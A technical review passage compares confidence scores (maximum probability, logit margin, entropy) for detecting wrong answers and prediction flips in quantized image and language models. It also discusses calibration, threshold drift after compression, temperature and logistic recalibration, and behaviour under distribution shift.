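Later tests give similar results. Kalita and Singh compared the scores on image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet, with only the last layer trained on the new task. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from scratch. *One Model, Two Precisions* tested 8-bit versions of two small language models on 4,199 multiple-choice questions. It is the only one of the three to score a compressed model's answers. The table gives the AUROC for errors.

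| Test | Maximum probability | Logit margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four convolutional networks, CIFAR-10 | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.873 |
| The same, STL-10 (photographs) | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.940 |
| The same, Intel scenes | 0.892 | 0.891 | 0.884 |
| The same, OCTMNIST (retinal scans) | 0.778 | 0.773 | 0.782 |
| Three vision transformers, all four datasets | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.878 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.923 | not tested | 0.923 |
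| Qwen3-0.6B, 8-bit | 0.680 | 0.671 | 0.682 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 8-bit | 0.766 | 0.763 | 0.767 |

No score is best at finding wrong answers in every test. Entropy is about 0.01 behind maximum probability on the photographs, slightly ahead on the retinal scans, and level or slightly ahead on the language models. The margin is best only on the transformers. For finding flips, however, the margin beat entropy by as much as 0.17 in the tests by Hu and colleagues.

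Some of the small gaps are real. On Qwen3-0.6B, the margin scored 0.012 below entropy, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.020. The interval is this narrow because both scores ranked the same questions. On the same model, the gap between entropy and maximum probability could be due to chance. On Qwen3-1.7B, entropy scored slightly above maximum probability, and the interval excludes zero. A perfectly accurate maximum probability would have done at least as well as entropy, so this gap suggests that the model's probabilities are somewhat inaccurate.

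Other recent comparisons fit this pattern. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), the top-two margin scored lower than maximum probability in all four comparisons on two language models, by 0.002 on Qwen and by about 0.015 on Jais. *TCP<sub>α</sub>* (2026), which predicts failures in music classification, found that maximum probability, entropy and the margin performed alike. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026), the Gini version of DOCTOR scored 0.001 to 0.003 below maximum probability on three networks tested with unusual and distorted ImageNet pictures.

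AUROC depends much more on the task and the model than on the choice of score. Entropy's AUROC for the 8-bit Qwen3-0.6B was 0.757 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but 0.568 on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text. For the larger Qwen3-1.7B, the figures were 0.839 and 0.677.

A modest AUROC also limits what rejection can achieve. When Qwen3-0.6B answered only the half of the questions with the lowest entropy, its accuracy rose from 49.6% to 62.3%, so more than a third of the accepted answers were still wrong. (Asking again with the options in a different order detected errors better, but required a second run of the model.)

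For the same Qwen3-0.6B, the logit margin had an AUROC of 0.959 for detecting flips in the earlier next-token test, but 0.671 for detecting errors here. The tasks differ, so this comparison is inexact, but a large gap makes sense because flips depend mainly on the margin and the rounding noise, while correctness also depends on facts that the model may never have learned.

A score can therefore have a low AUROC even when its probabilities are accurate. When *One Model, Two Precisions* divided all of Qwen3-0.6B's answers into thirds by entropy, the error rates were 29.5%, 56.2% and 65.8%. A score that assigned each answer the error rate of its third would be perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC would be only 0.66. The model was guessing on many questions, and its output contains little that distinguishes lucky guesses from unlucky ones.

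Kalita and Singh also tested stability as a sign of correctness. They made six small changes to each image, such as a slight blur or a 2° rotation, and counted how often the label stayed the same. This count had an AUROC of 0.700 for detecting errors, compared with 0.876 for maximum probability. Part of the difference comes from ties, since the count has only seven possible values. But they also found that, at a fixed margin, wrong answers changed hardly more than right ones when the image was altered.

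### Wrong answers with low entropy

Some wrong predictions look reliable by every score. Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, object to entropy and the Gini score because both are very low for overconfident predictions, even wrong ones. Switching to maximum probability or the margin doesn't solve this, because a prediction with very low entropy also looks confident by those scores. Entropy is never less than −log p₁, where p₁ is the maximum probability, so an entropy of 0.1 nats implies a maximum probability of at least 0.90 and a probability margin of at least 0.81.

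*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) gives an idea of how common confident errors are. The decision models in the table, like Clef, choose from a fixed set of options. Each answered about 1,270 questions.

| Model | AUROC for errors | Answers with probability of at least 0.90 | Share of those that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
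| JEV 1.13 | 0.901 | 877 | 1.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 0.895 | 979 | 2.7% |
| Clef | 0.865 | 832 | 3.4% |
| Mercury Decide | 0.865 | 1,042 | 7.4% |
| Solar Decide | 0.811 | 1,017 | 10.8% |
| Kev 4B | 0.784 | 199 | 3.0% |

Clef and Mercury Decide have the same AUROC, but a user who trusts answers with a probability above 0.90 would get more than twice the error rate with Mercury Decide as with Clef. If the probabilities were accurate, at most 10% of these answers would be wrong, and Solar Decide is slightly above that limit. Kev 4B has the lowest AUROC but few confident errors, because it seldom gives such a high probability.

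Confident errors still tend to have somewhat lower scores than confident right answers. In Kalita and Singh's experiments, each run had about 600 images with a maximum probability of at least 0.90, of which about 15 were misclassified. The margin's AUROC on these images was 0.773, lower than its 0.874 on all images but well above chance.

Wrong answers are harder to detect in generated computer programs. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) measured entropy at each token as a language model wrote code. Programs that failed their tests had slightly higher average entropy than those that passed, but the two groups overlapped heavily. Looking only at the tenth of tokens with the highest entropy didn't separate them either. One likely reason is that a program can follow a mistaken plan in which each next token is obvious.

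Any score computed from the logits alone gives two inputs with identical logits the same value, even if one answer is right and the other wrong. Maximum probability keeps less information than the logits do. Shin and Kim show that for a vision transformer with 768 internal features, small changes in 767 of the 768 independent directions around an input have no first-order effect on maximum probability.

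Using the discarded features does not necessarily improve error detection. Gogulapati measured how far each image's features lay from the average for its predicted class. This distance detected errors with an AUROC of 0.822. Combining it with entropy and maximum probability gave 0.881, worse than the 0.923 of either score alone. The test covered only one network and one fairly simple distance, so other ways of using the features may work better.

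Another approach is to learn which patterns of probabilities accompany errors. The Gini score treats all pairs of classes alike, but Dadalto and colleagues give each pair its own weight, learned from answers labelled right or wrong. Their score can flag a confident answer if the remaining probability falls on a class that the model often confuses with the predicted one. With thresholds set to accept 95% of the right answers, it accepted the smallest share of errors in 11 of 20 experiments. However, its AUROC was similar to those of the older scores, so the overall gain was limited.

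### Why many flips cost little accuracy

Low confidence is an imperfect sign of error, but enough low-confidence answers are wrong to explain why compression can change many answers with little loss of accuracy. Xia, Ha and colleagues (2021) argue in *An Underexplored Dilemma between Confidence and Calibration in Quantized Neural Networks* that low-confidence answers change most easily, but that many of them are already wrong, and changing a wrong answer cannot lower accuracy.

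If the probabilities for the retriever photograph were accurate, for example, the original label was right with probability 0.14 and the new one with probability 0.12. Both were wrong with probability 0.74, so the flip most likely replaced one mistake with another. It lowered the probability of a correct answer by 0.02.

The noise model gives a rough estimate of how many flips are harmful. If margins are evenly spread, the average logit margin of a flipped answer is 0.63σ, or 0.32 when σ = 0.5. With two classes and accurate probabilities, that margin means probabilities of about 0.58 and 0.42. Of every 100 flips, about 58 would be harmful and 42 helpful, a net loss of 16 right answers. If 3% of all answers flipped, accuracy would fall by only about half a percentage point.

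Halving σ halves the number of flips and roughly halves the net loss per flip, so the accuracy loss falls to about a quarter. Accuracy should therefore fall increasingly fast as the noise grows.

Xia and colleagues tested ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, keeping the activations at 8 bits while reducing the weights from 8 bits to 4. At first, mainly low-confidence answers changed, and the error rate rose by far less than the share of changed answers. As they removed more bits, confident answers began to change too, and each changed answer reduced accuracy more on average. ResNet-20 and MobileNetV2 followed the same pattern, although MobileNetV2 was more fragile.

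### Can overconfidence protect accuracy?

Xia and colleagues also argue that overconfidence could make accuracy more robust to quantization. Answers that are more likely right than wrong are best left unchanged, and higher confidence makes them harder to change. Low-confidence answers change more easily, but if the model is overconfident, fewer of them were right than their probabilities suggest, so changing them loses less accuracy. If this argument is correct, training a network to be better calibrated could make its accuracy less robust to quantization.

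Their evidence is a comparison of two networks, ResNet-50 and the much more overconfident ResNet-56. When answers with a confidence above 0.5 started to change, the accuracy lost per changed answer rose more slowly for ResNet-56. But the two networks also differ in size, training data and number of classes, and quantizing them to the same number of bits may produce different noise in each. A fairer test would be to train one architecture on the same data to several levels of confidence and then quantize all the copies. They suggest testing networks trained with label smoothing or a calibration objective, but did not test any.

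Overconfidence alone cannot protect a model. Doubling all the weights and biases in the last layer doubles every logit and makes the model more confident, but it also doubles the rounding steps for those weights. The margins and the noise grow by the same factor, so the same answers flip. For the same reason, a temperature applied after training can improve calibration without making the network more fragile. Any protection must come from training that widens the margins of right answers relative to the noise, which can happen along with overconfidence.

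### Right and wrong answers in language models

Dutta and colleagues measured how margins, errors and flips are related on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions. Their "top margin" is the difference in probability between the two most probable answer options. The next table gives the average top margin for the source models' right and wrong answers, and the share of each that changed after 4-bit quantization with the bitsandbytes library.

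| Model | Average margin, right answers | Average margin, wrong answers | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 0.715 | 0.493 | 12.8% | 19.9% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 0.720 | 0.435 | 8.7% | 16.9% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 0.758 | 0.434 | 5.0% | 13.2% |
| Yi, 6 billion | 0.720 | 0.363 | 10.3% | 23.9% |
| Yi, 34 billion | 0.824 | 0.469 | 6.0% | 19.4% |

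In every model, wrong answers had smaller margins than right answers and changed more often. Dutta and colleagues say that wrong answers changed at least twice as often, but in the smallest Llama model the ratio was between 1.4 and 1.8 for all five quantizers they tried. That model also had the smallest difference in margin between right and wrong answers.

The difference in margin was not always large on other benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, the smallest Llama model had an average margin of 0.042 for right answers and 0.039 for wrong ones. These margins are not comparable with those on MMLU, because each option is a longer text instead of a single letter. But the two averages are so close that the margin probably does little to identify the wrong answers.

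Heavier damage also weakens the pattern, as in the image tests. Under a mild 8-bit method, the 34-billion-parameter Yi model changed 1.6% of its right answers and 7.8% of its wrong ones, a ratio of nearly five. With 4-bit bitsandbytes, the ratio was about three. SmoothQuant, another 8-bit method, worked badly on this model and changed 36.4% of the right answers and 55.2% of the wrong ones, a ratio of only 1.5. Many of the changed answers must have had large margins, and large-margin answers are the most likely to have been right.

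## How compression alters the scores and their thresholds

Several of the flip detectors described so far use the source model's margins, but a phone that runs only the compressed model cannot compute those. It has to use the compressed model's own scores, often with a threshold that engineers chose for the source model. Compression can change the scores even when it does not change the answer.

Kumar, Baruah and colleagues (2026) prove for two classes that compression can raise entropy without changing the predicted class, in *Reliability-Preserving Compression for Deployable Medical Image Segmentation*. Suppose the source model gives the two classes logits of a and 0, where a is positive. Compression lowers the first logit by δ and raises the second by δ, so the logit margin falls from a to a − 2δ. If δ is less than a/2, the margin stays positive and the predicted class doesn't change.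 With two classes, a smaller margin always means a higher entropy, so the entropy rises.

For example, with a = 2 and δ = 0.5, the margin falls from 2 to 1, the maximum probability falls from 0.88 to 0.73, and the entropy rises from 0.37 to 0.58 nats. A system that flags every answer with a maximum probability below 0.80 would now flag this one. If δ were negative, the margin would widen, and a doubtful answer could go unflagged. The proof shows that scores can change without a flip, but not in which direction they usually change.

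### Error detection in compressed medical networks

Kumar and colleagues tested segmentation networks, which assign a class such as "prostate" or "background" to every point of a medical scan. The Dice score measures how well the predicted region overlaps the true one, and 1 is a perfect match. The first three columns of figures below give results for the 32-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions. The last column gives the rank correlation between the entropies of the compressed and 32-bit versions.

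| Scans | Dice | ECE | AUROC for errors | Entropy correlation, 8-bit / 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 0.886 / 0.886 / 0.881 | 0.103 / 0.103 / 0.114 | 0.588 / 0.588 / 0.585 | 0.94 / 0.32 |
| Lung infection | 0.785 / 0.785 / 0.651 | 0.206 / 0.206 / 0.365 | 0.583 / 0.585 / 0.546 | 0.93 / 0.12 |
| Abdominal organs | 0.778 / 0.778 / 0.745 | 0.053 / 0.053 / 0.070 | 0.872 / 0.872 / 0.860 | 1.00 / 0.91 |
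| Brain tumours | 0.733 / 0.734 / 0.646 | 0.087 / 0.085 / 0.120 | 0.872 / 0.875 / 0.847 | 1.00 / 0.53 |

Quantizing to 8 bits changed almost nothing. Quantizing to 4 bits raised ECE on all four tasks and lowered the AUROC for detecting errors by 0.003 to 0.037.

The prostate network is an exception. Its 4-bit entropies correlated only weakly with the original ones, yet they detected errors about as well, which was not much better than guessing. A 2-bit version had an even lower correlation, 0.22, and a slightly higher AUROC, 0.605. This is probably partly because most points in a scan are easy and have an entropy close to zero, so reordering them lowers the correlation but hardly affects error detection. A low correlation therefore does not show that the scores have become less useful.

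ECE can be misleading too. A 2-bit version of the lung network had a lower ECE than the original (0.157 against 0.206), but the area under its risk-coverage curve was almost five times as large (0.022 against 0.0046). The two measures probably cover different points of the scan, because an area of 0.0046 implies an error rate of 1% or less, which is too low for a very confident network to have an ECE of 0.2.

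To limit the drift, Kumar and colleagues choose the number of bits layer by layer. They lower a layer's precision only if the whole network stays within set limits on Dice, ECE, entropy correlation and the risk-coverage area, measured on labelled scans. Their compressed prostate network was 7.3 times smaller than the original and had an entropy correlation of 0.97, while the plain 4-bit version was 7.9 times smaller and had a correlation of 0.32. The AUROC for detecting errors with their compressed network was still only 0.588, because the method preserves the original scores, which were already weak.

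### Even and uneven changes in the margin

Suppose a two-class model classifies six inputs, and the system flags every prediction with a logit margin below 1.25. Compression changes the margins in one of two ways, without changing any prediction.

| Input | Answer | Source margin | Every margin cut by a fifth | Uneven change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | right | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
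| C | wrong | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| D | right | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| E | right | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| F | right | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Flagged | | A, B | A, B, C | A, B, D |
| AUROC for errors | | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.75 |

When every margin shrinks by a fifth, the order of the inputs stays the same, and so does the AUROC. But the old threshold of 1.25 now flags three inputs instead of two. Lowering it by a fifth, to 1.0, flags only the original two again. Thresholds on maximum probability have the same problem. After this shrinkage, a threshold of 0.80 flags every answer to which the source model gave a probability below 0.85.

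In the last column the average margin also falls by a fifth, but C's margin grows while D's shrinks by almost half. The system still flags three inputs, but they now include the correctly classified D instead of the misclassified C. A new threshold cannot fix this, because to catch C the system would have to flag every margin up to 1.7, including those of B and D.

Compression can therefore make an old threshold unsuitable without changing the AUROC. It can also change how the scores rank inputs while the number of flagged inputs stays the same. The straight-line fits of new margins against old ones suggested that real models can show both kinds of change.

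### Drift in language models

*HiFA4* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from Huawei, rounds only the attention step of language models to 4 bits. Attention combines information from different parts of a text by taking weighted averages. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag, simple 4-bit rounding moved the distribution of logit margins noticeably downward. The comparison included only questions that the original and both 4-bit versions answered correctly, so the shift was not caused by extra wrong answers, which tend to have smaller margins.

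Their improved rounding method, also called HiFA4, almost restored the original margin distribution on TruthfulQA and partly restored it on HellaSwag. It also cut the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's flip rate on MMLU from 16.3% to 8.2%, and harmful flips from 1,071 to 465.

Dong and colleagues found a systematic error in the simple method. The weights in an attention average should add up to 1, but the simple method rounds the weights and still divides by the sum of the unrounded ones. In the first layer of Qwen3, the sum of the rounded weights was too low in all 3.6 million blocks measured, typically by 6.4%, which makes the output too small. Dividing by the sum of the rounded weights removes the error. The error probably explains only a little of the damage, since adding this fix to a version that already had another correction lowered MMLU flips only from 1,595 to 1,476.

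Another way to limit drift is to choose the range-setting data with the scores in mind. Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, using eight language models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, nine benchmarks and 22 comparison methods. Most of the compressed models were 4-bit versions made with GPTQ, which normally uses generic text to choose its rounded weights. Yang and colleagues instead ran the source model on 1,024 training questions, picked those with the smallest probability margins, and mixed them with ordinary samples to make a set of 128.

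They expected the best mixture to depend on the task. On SQuAD2, where the model has to decide whether a passage answers a question, 75% of the questions in the best set had small margins. With that set, the compressed models agreed with their source models on 85.0% of decisions, compared with 74.5% with Wikipedia text and 82.7% with randomly chosen questions.

However, much of the variation between recipes came from one model, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The published averages imply that the best recipe's agreement on this model was about 24%, worse than guessing between two options. Without this model, the best recipe's agreement was 93.6%, slightly above the 91.4 to 93.3% for seven alternative recipes.

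On six other benchmarks, the choice of quantizer affected agreement more than the choice of range-setting data. The 75% mixture gave 81.8% agreement, compared with 83.6% for random questions from the same kinds of task. NF4, a different 4-bit format that needs no range-setting data, reached 86.4%.

The scores changed under every recipe. Across all nine benchmarks, the probability margin changed by an average of 0.19 with Wikipedia text and by 0.14 to 0.15 with most of the other recipes and NF4. On the six broader benchmarks, the random-questions recipe lowered the average maximum probability from 0.84 to 0.81 for right answers and from 0.71 to 0.68 for wrong ones. The gap between these averages narrowed only slightly, from 13.5 to 12.5 points. After such a drop, a threshold carried over from the source model would usually flag more answers.

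### Does compression make the probabilities less accurate?

Calibration doesn't worsen if confidence and accuracy fall by the same amount. Expected calibration error (ECE) rises when the gap between them widens. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) reports that the 16-bit version of Qwen3-0.6B had an average maximum probability of 0.68 but an accuracy of 0.49, with an ECE of 0.182. At 4 bits, accuracy dropped while confidence stayed about the same, and ECE rose to 0.332. For Qwen3-1.7B, ECE rose from 0.240 to 0.284.

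Two studies of image classifiers had different results on whether pruning worsens calibration. *Uncovering the Hidden Cost of Model Compression* (Misra, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2023) found that pruned networks had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than the unpruned network on all eight datasets tested. Quantized networks, even at 2 bits, had an ECE equal to or lower than that of their full-precision versions. *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs* (Mitra, Schwalbe and Klein, 2024) found that removing individual weights lowered ECE at every pruning level tested. Removing whole filters or channels left ECE similar or lower up to a pruning ratio of 40 or 50%, and raised it slightly beyond that.

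The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this.

| | Misra and colleagues | Mitra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks pruned | ResNet-50 | VGG and ResNet networks |
| Pruning ratio | up to 98% | 10 to 70% |
| Original training data | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
| Training after pruning | weights frozen; a learned border around each image | 40 more rounds on CIFAR-10 |
| Test data | eight other datasets | CIFAR-10 |

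The most important difference is probably the training after pruning. In the study by Mitra and colleagues, each pruned network could adjust its confidence on the task they then tested. Misra and colleagues transferred their networks to new tasks by visual prompting, which learns a border to add to every image and matches the old classes to new ones. This leaves the network's weights unchanged, so it may work especially poorly for heavily pruned networks.

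The amount of pruning also matters, and in some cases the ratios overstate how much Mitra and colleagues removed. In ResNet-110, a filter-pruning ratio of 50% applied only to the first layer of each block in the first of three stages. The pruned networks received 40 extra rounds of training that the unpruned networks do not seem to have received, so some of the improvement could come from training instead of pruning.

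Misra and colleagues explain their results in terms of confidence. As quantization lowered accuracy, the networks became less confident in their right answers, and their probabilities on wrong answers became more evenly spread. Pruned networks were at least as confident in their wrong answers as the original networks. However, the researchers pruned convolutional networks and quantized vision transformers, and their quantization method involved further training. The difference may therefore come from the architectures or the training, so it doesn't show that quantization is generally safer for calibration.

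Results on other models are also evidence against such a rule. The 4-bit medical networks all had a higher ECE than their originals. In Yang and colleagues' tests, ECE got worse in 58 to 74% of the 72 pairings of model and benchmark, depending on the 4-bit method.

Some small differences may come from the measure used. The usual ECE divides the range of confidence into bins of equal width, so most of a confident model's answers fall in the top bin, where overconfidence on some can cancel underconfidence on others. Mitra and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of images, which spreads the confident answers over more bins. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) uses adaptive calibration error, which also has equally filled bins but checks the probability of every class, not just the predicted one, so its values are not comparable with ordinary ECE.

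### Temperature scaling

Engineers can often correct overconfidence without changing the network. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that successfully recalibrated quantized models, and takes this as a sign that much of the distortion is systematic.

The simplest method is temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a number T, the temperature, before softmax. Engineers choose the T that makes the probabilities best fit a set of labelled examples. If compression has shrunk every margin by a fifth, T = 0.8 undoes the change exactly. In that case, engineers could find T without labels by comparing the margins of the original and compressed models on the same inputs.

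Like any rescaling of the logits, temperature scaling doesn't change the answers or their ranking by logit margin, so it can't reverse a flip or correct a wrong answer. It could not repair the uneven change in the example above, because C and D would need different temperatures. A related limit is that the size of the calibration error often depends on how confident the answer is. *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) addresses this by letting the temperature vary with confidence.

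Yang and colleagues fitted one temperature for each model and benchmark pair. Before scaling, the ECE of four quantized versions was 0.002 to 0.015 higher than the source model's on the six broader benchmarks. After scaling, it was 0.048 to 0.056 lower, while accuracy and agreement with the source model did not change. The source models' probabilities were not rescaled and would probably have improved too, so this does not mean that the compressed models had become better than the originals.

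Fitting the labels better can also move the scores further from the source model's. In a separate test, an adaptive form of temperature scaling raised the average difference in probability margin from the source model from 0.153 to 0.239. More flexible methods that can adjust each class separately raised accuracy from 68.3% to about 70% but lowered agreement with the source model from 82.5% to between 77.1% and 81.5%. An operator therefore has to decide whether the probabilities should match the correct labels or the source model.

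### Logistic recalibration

Logistic recalibration fits an S-shaped curve that turns a score directly into a chance of error. For a logit margin m, the formula is

chance of an error = 1 / (1 + exp(bm − a))

and labelled answers determine a and b. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, an answer with a margin of 0 has a 55% chance of being wrong, and one with a margin of 2 has a 20% chance. Temperature scaling could not produce the first figure for a two-class model, because a tie always gives each class 50%.

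*One Model, Two Precisions* fitted calibration curves for the 8-bit Qwen3-0.6B on half of 8,398 questions and tested them on the other half. The raw maximum probability had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.181. A curve fitted to entropy lowered the ECE to 0.032, and one that combined entropy, maximum probability and the logit margin lowered it to 0.014. Compression did not cause most of the overconfidence, since *Bits or permutations?* found an ECE of 0.182 for the 16-bit model.

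For the larger Qwen3-1.7B, recalibrating with entropy alone gave an ECE of 0.073, while using all three scores gave 0.021. A recalibrated model therefore still needs to be checked on answers that were not used to fit the curve.

Better calibration did not help find wrong answers. On Qwen3-0.6B, the combination of three scores had the same AUROC for errors as entropy alone. Recalibration gives an operator a more accurate estimate of the risk of error but does not reduce that risk.

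### Setting a new threshold

The safest way to set a threshold is to run the exact compressed build on labelled inputs. Suppose engineers have 2,000 of them and will accept an error rate of 2% on the answers the system gives. They sort the inputs by the compressed model's margin and count the errors above each possible threshold:

| Smallest margin accepted | Inputs answered | Errors | Coverage | Selective risk |
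|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1,700 | 68 | 85% | 4.0% |
| 1.5 | 1,500 | 36 | 75% | 2.4% |
| 2.0 | 1,300 | 20 | 65% | 1.5% |

If the source model's threshold was 1.5, keeping it would break the 2% limit. A threshold of 2.0 meets the limit on these inputs but passes on another 200. Because this result rests on only 20 errors, the 95% interval for the true error rate runs from about 1.0% to 2.4%. Engineers who need more certainty can collect more labels or choose a stricter threshold. They should also test the chosen threshold on fresh labelled inputs, because the one that looks best on a single sample does so partly by luck.

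Engineers can set some thresholds without labels. If reviewers can check a tenth of the inputs, engineers can use the compressed model's scores on recent unlabelled data to set a threshold that flags the tenth with the smallest margins. If compression shrinks all the margins evenly, this method still flags the same inputs. To set a threshold for flips, engineers need the original and compressed models' answers on the same inputs, but no labels.

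Each of these thresholds is specific to one build. Changing only the data used to set the ranges can change which inputs flip, so a rebuilt model needs a new check even if the recipe and the number of bits stay the same. The inputs used for the check also need to resemble those the model receives in use, since a threshold can fail on new kinds of data.

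## How the scores behave under distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it receives in use. Covariate shift changes the inputs but not the classes, as when fog makes familiar road signs harder to read. Label shift here means that inputs come from classes the model was not trained on, such as foreign road signs, so any prediction is wrong.

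Distribution shift can move more inputs close to a decision boundary, where compression easily changes their predicted class. It can also cause confident errors far from any boundary. In both cases, a score threshold chosen on unshifted data may no longer give the expected error rate.

A small calculation shows how these effects differ. Suppose a two-class model reduces each input to a number x and predicts the class from its sign. The average of x is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both. The system answers only when x is at least 0.5 away from zero. In one shift, fog moves these averages to 0.5 and −0.5. In another, a tenth of each class looks just like the other class.

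| | Ordinary data | Fog | A tenth look like the other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate if the system answers everything | 2.3% | 15.9% | 11.8% |
| Coverage at the old threshold | 84% | 52% | 84% |
| Selective risk at the old threshold | 0.16% | 4.4% | 10.1% |
| Flips caused by slight compression (ordinary = 1) | 1 | 4.5 | 1 |

In fog, flips become 4.5 times as common and the system answers fewer inputs. Raising the required distance to 0.95 lowers the selective risk to 1%, but the system then answers only 19% of inputs.

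The other shift does not change the coverage or the number of flips, so the scores do not indicate a problem. No threshold can bring the selective risk below 10%, because 10% of even the most confident predictions are wrong.

### Flips on shifted test sets

Hu and colleagues also counted flips on shifted data: 16 versions of the MNIST digits, 19 kinds of distorted CIFAR-10 images, iWildCam photographs from cameras in new places, and reviews from two other sources. These and the four ordinary test sets make up their 42 sets. They report more flips on shifted data than on ordinary data in 241 of 294 comparisons (82%), with increases of up to 5.28 percentage points.

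Their published tables give slightly different figures. A recount gives more flips in 223 of 300 comparisons, or 74%. Eight of the remaining 77 could only be ties, because one MNIST version leaves the digits unchanged. The 5.28-point increase comes from LeNet-1 with TensorFlow Lite's 8-bit conversion, which flipped 14 of 10,000 ordinary digits and 542 foggy ones. Core ML's 8-bit ResNet-20 had a larger increase of 5.73 points, from 181 flips on ordinary images to 754 on images blurred as if through frosted glass.

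TensorFlow Lite's 8-bit builds for CIFAR-10 account for nearly half of the exceptions. Their flips increased on shifted data in only 5 of 38 comparisons. The counts for one network, NiN, look suspicious. It flipped 514 answers on ordinary images, 51 to 164 on fifteen kinds of distortion, and 604 to 883 on the last four alphabetically (snow, spatter, speckle noise and zoom blur). A change in the build or the test software partway through would explain this pattern better than any property of the images. Without the two TensorFlow Lite columns, flips increased in 218 of 262 comparisons, or 83%.

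The raw iWildCam counts are also misleading because the two test sets differ in size. Liang and colleagues list 8,154 photographs in the ordinary test set and 42,791 in the shifted one for the same benchmark. Dividing the counts by these sizes gives the flip rates.

| Network and build | Flips, ordinary | Flips, new cameras | Rate, ordinary | Rate, new cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, TensorFlow Lite 8-bit | 2,830 | 14,279 | 34.7% | 33.4% |
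| DenseNet-121, TensorFlow Lite 16-bit | 167 | 1,105 | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| DenseNet-121, Core ML 8-bit | 2,035 | 11,095 | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DenseNet-121, Core ML 16-bit | 34 | 216 | 0.42% | 0.50% |
| ResNet-50, TensorFlow Lite 8-bit | 326 | 2,158 | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| ResNet-50, TensorFlow Lite 16-bit | 187 | 1,270 | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| ResNet-50, Core ML 8-bit | 226 | 1,811 | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| ResNet-50, Core ML 16-bit | 16 | 128 | 0.20% | 0.30% |

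The counts rise five- to eightfold, but the rates rise by at most about half, and one falls slightly. Moving to new cameras therefore had a much smaller effect than fog had on LeNet-1.

The extra flips could come from more inputs near the boundary or from more noise. Noise could increase because a converter chooses its activation ranges from ordinary samples, and a distorted image may produce activations outside those ranges. Hu and colleagues do not give the margins for each shifted set, so their counts do not distinguish between the two causes.

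Harmful and helpful flips may also stop cancelling out under shift. On ordinary images, Core ML's 8-bit ResNet-20 flipped 181 answers and gained 0.36 points of accuracy. With Gaussian noise it flipped 499 and lost 2.67 points, while with zoom blur it flipped 392 and gained 1.98. In both shifted cases, the net change in correct answers was more than half the number of flips. Measuring accuracy only on ordinary images would not have revealed either change.

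Hu and colleagues found that quantization-aware training reduced flips on shifted data for TensorFlow Lite builds. Fewer flips don't guarantee better accuracy on that data. *Quantization Meets OOD* (2025) argues that such training methods aim to preserve performance on ordinary data and may lower it on shifted data.

### The margin on perturbed points

Liang and colleagues argue that the margin should still detect errors after a moderate shift, because most of the new errors will lie near the boundaries. They tested this with the same classifier in three cases, using the four Gaussian clouds from their demonstration of logit scaling. The first case used the original points. In the second, they moved every point by a random amount between −0.5 and 0.5 in each direction, and in the third, they increased the range to between −2 and 2.

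We calculate from this set-up that about 7% of answers are wrong in the first case, 14% in the second and 54% in the third. In the second case, some points landed deep inside another cloud's region, but most errors were still close to a boundary, and the margin still gave lower selective risks than maximum probability, DOCTOR and entropy. In the third case, the clouds were thoroughly mixed, and the margin lost its advantage at high coverage because a point far from every boundary could easily belong to a class other than the predicted one.

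Liang and colleagues consider the third case less worrying because nobody would deploy a classifier that is wrong so often. That is reasonable for a shift that affects all inputs, but a classifier with good overall accuracy can still be wrong most of the time on a small group. The second case also favours the margin, because the softmax scores were again computed with an underconfident logit scale.

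### ImageNet with distorted and unknown images

Their largest test used EVA, an image classifier with 88.8% accuracy on ImageNet. They combined the 50,000 ordinary test images with 950,000 distorted copies, with 17,256 photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes, or with both. The next table gives the average selective risk in per cent, first over coverages up to 10% and then over all coverages. Lower values are better.

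| Test images | Logit margin | Maximum probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.16 / 2.39 | 3.20 / 3.38 | 4.28 / 4.04 |
| Ordinary and distorted | 0.24 / 4.77 | 4.52 / 5.93 | 6.24 / 7.00 |
| Ordinary and unknown classes | 1.04 / 11.7 | 13.1 / 12.6 | 16.0 / 13.4 |
| All three | 0.34 / 5.43 | 5.21 / 6.56 | 7.04 / 7.61 |

The margin has the lowest risk in every row. In the third row, about a quarter of the images belong to unknown classes and EVA gets about 34% of all images wrong, so even a perfect ordering would have an average risk of 6.6% over all coverages. The last row is close to the second because unknown classes make up only 1.7% of that mixture.

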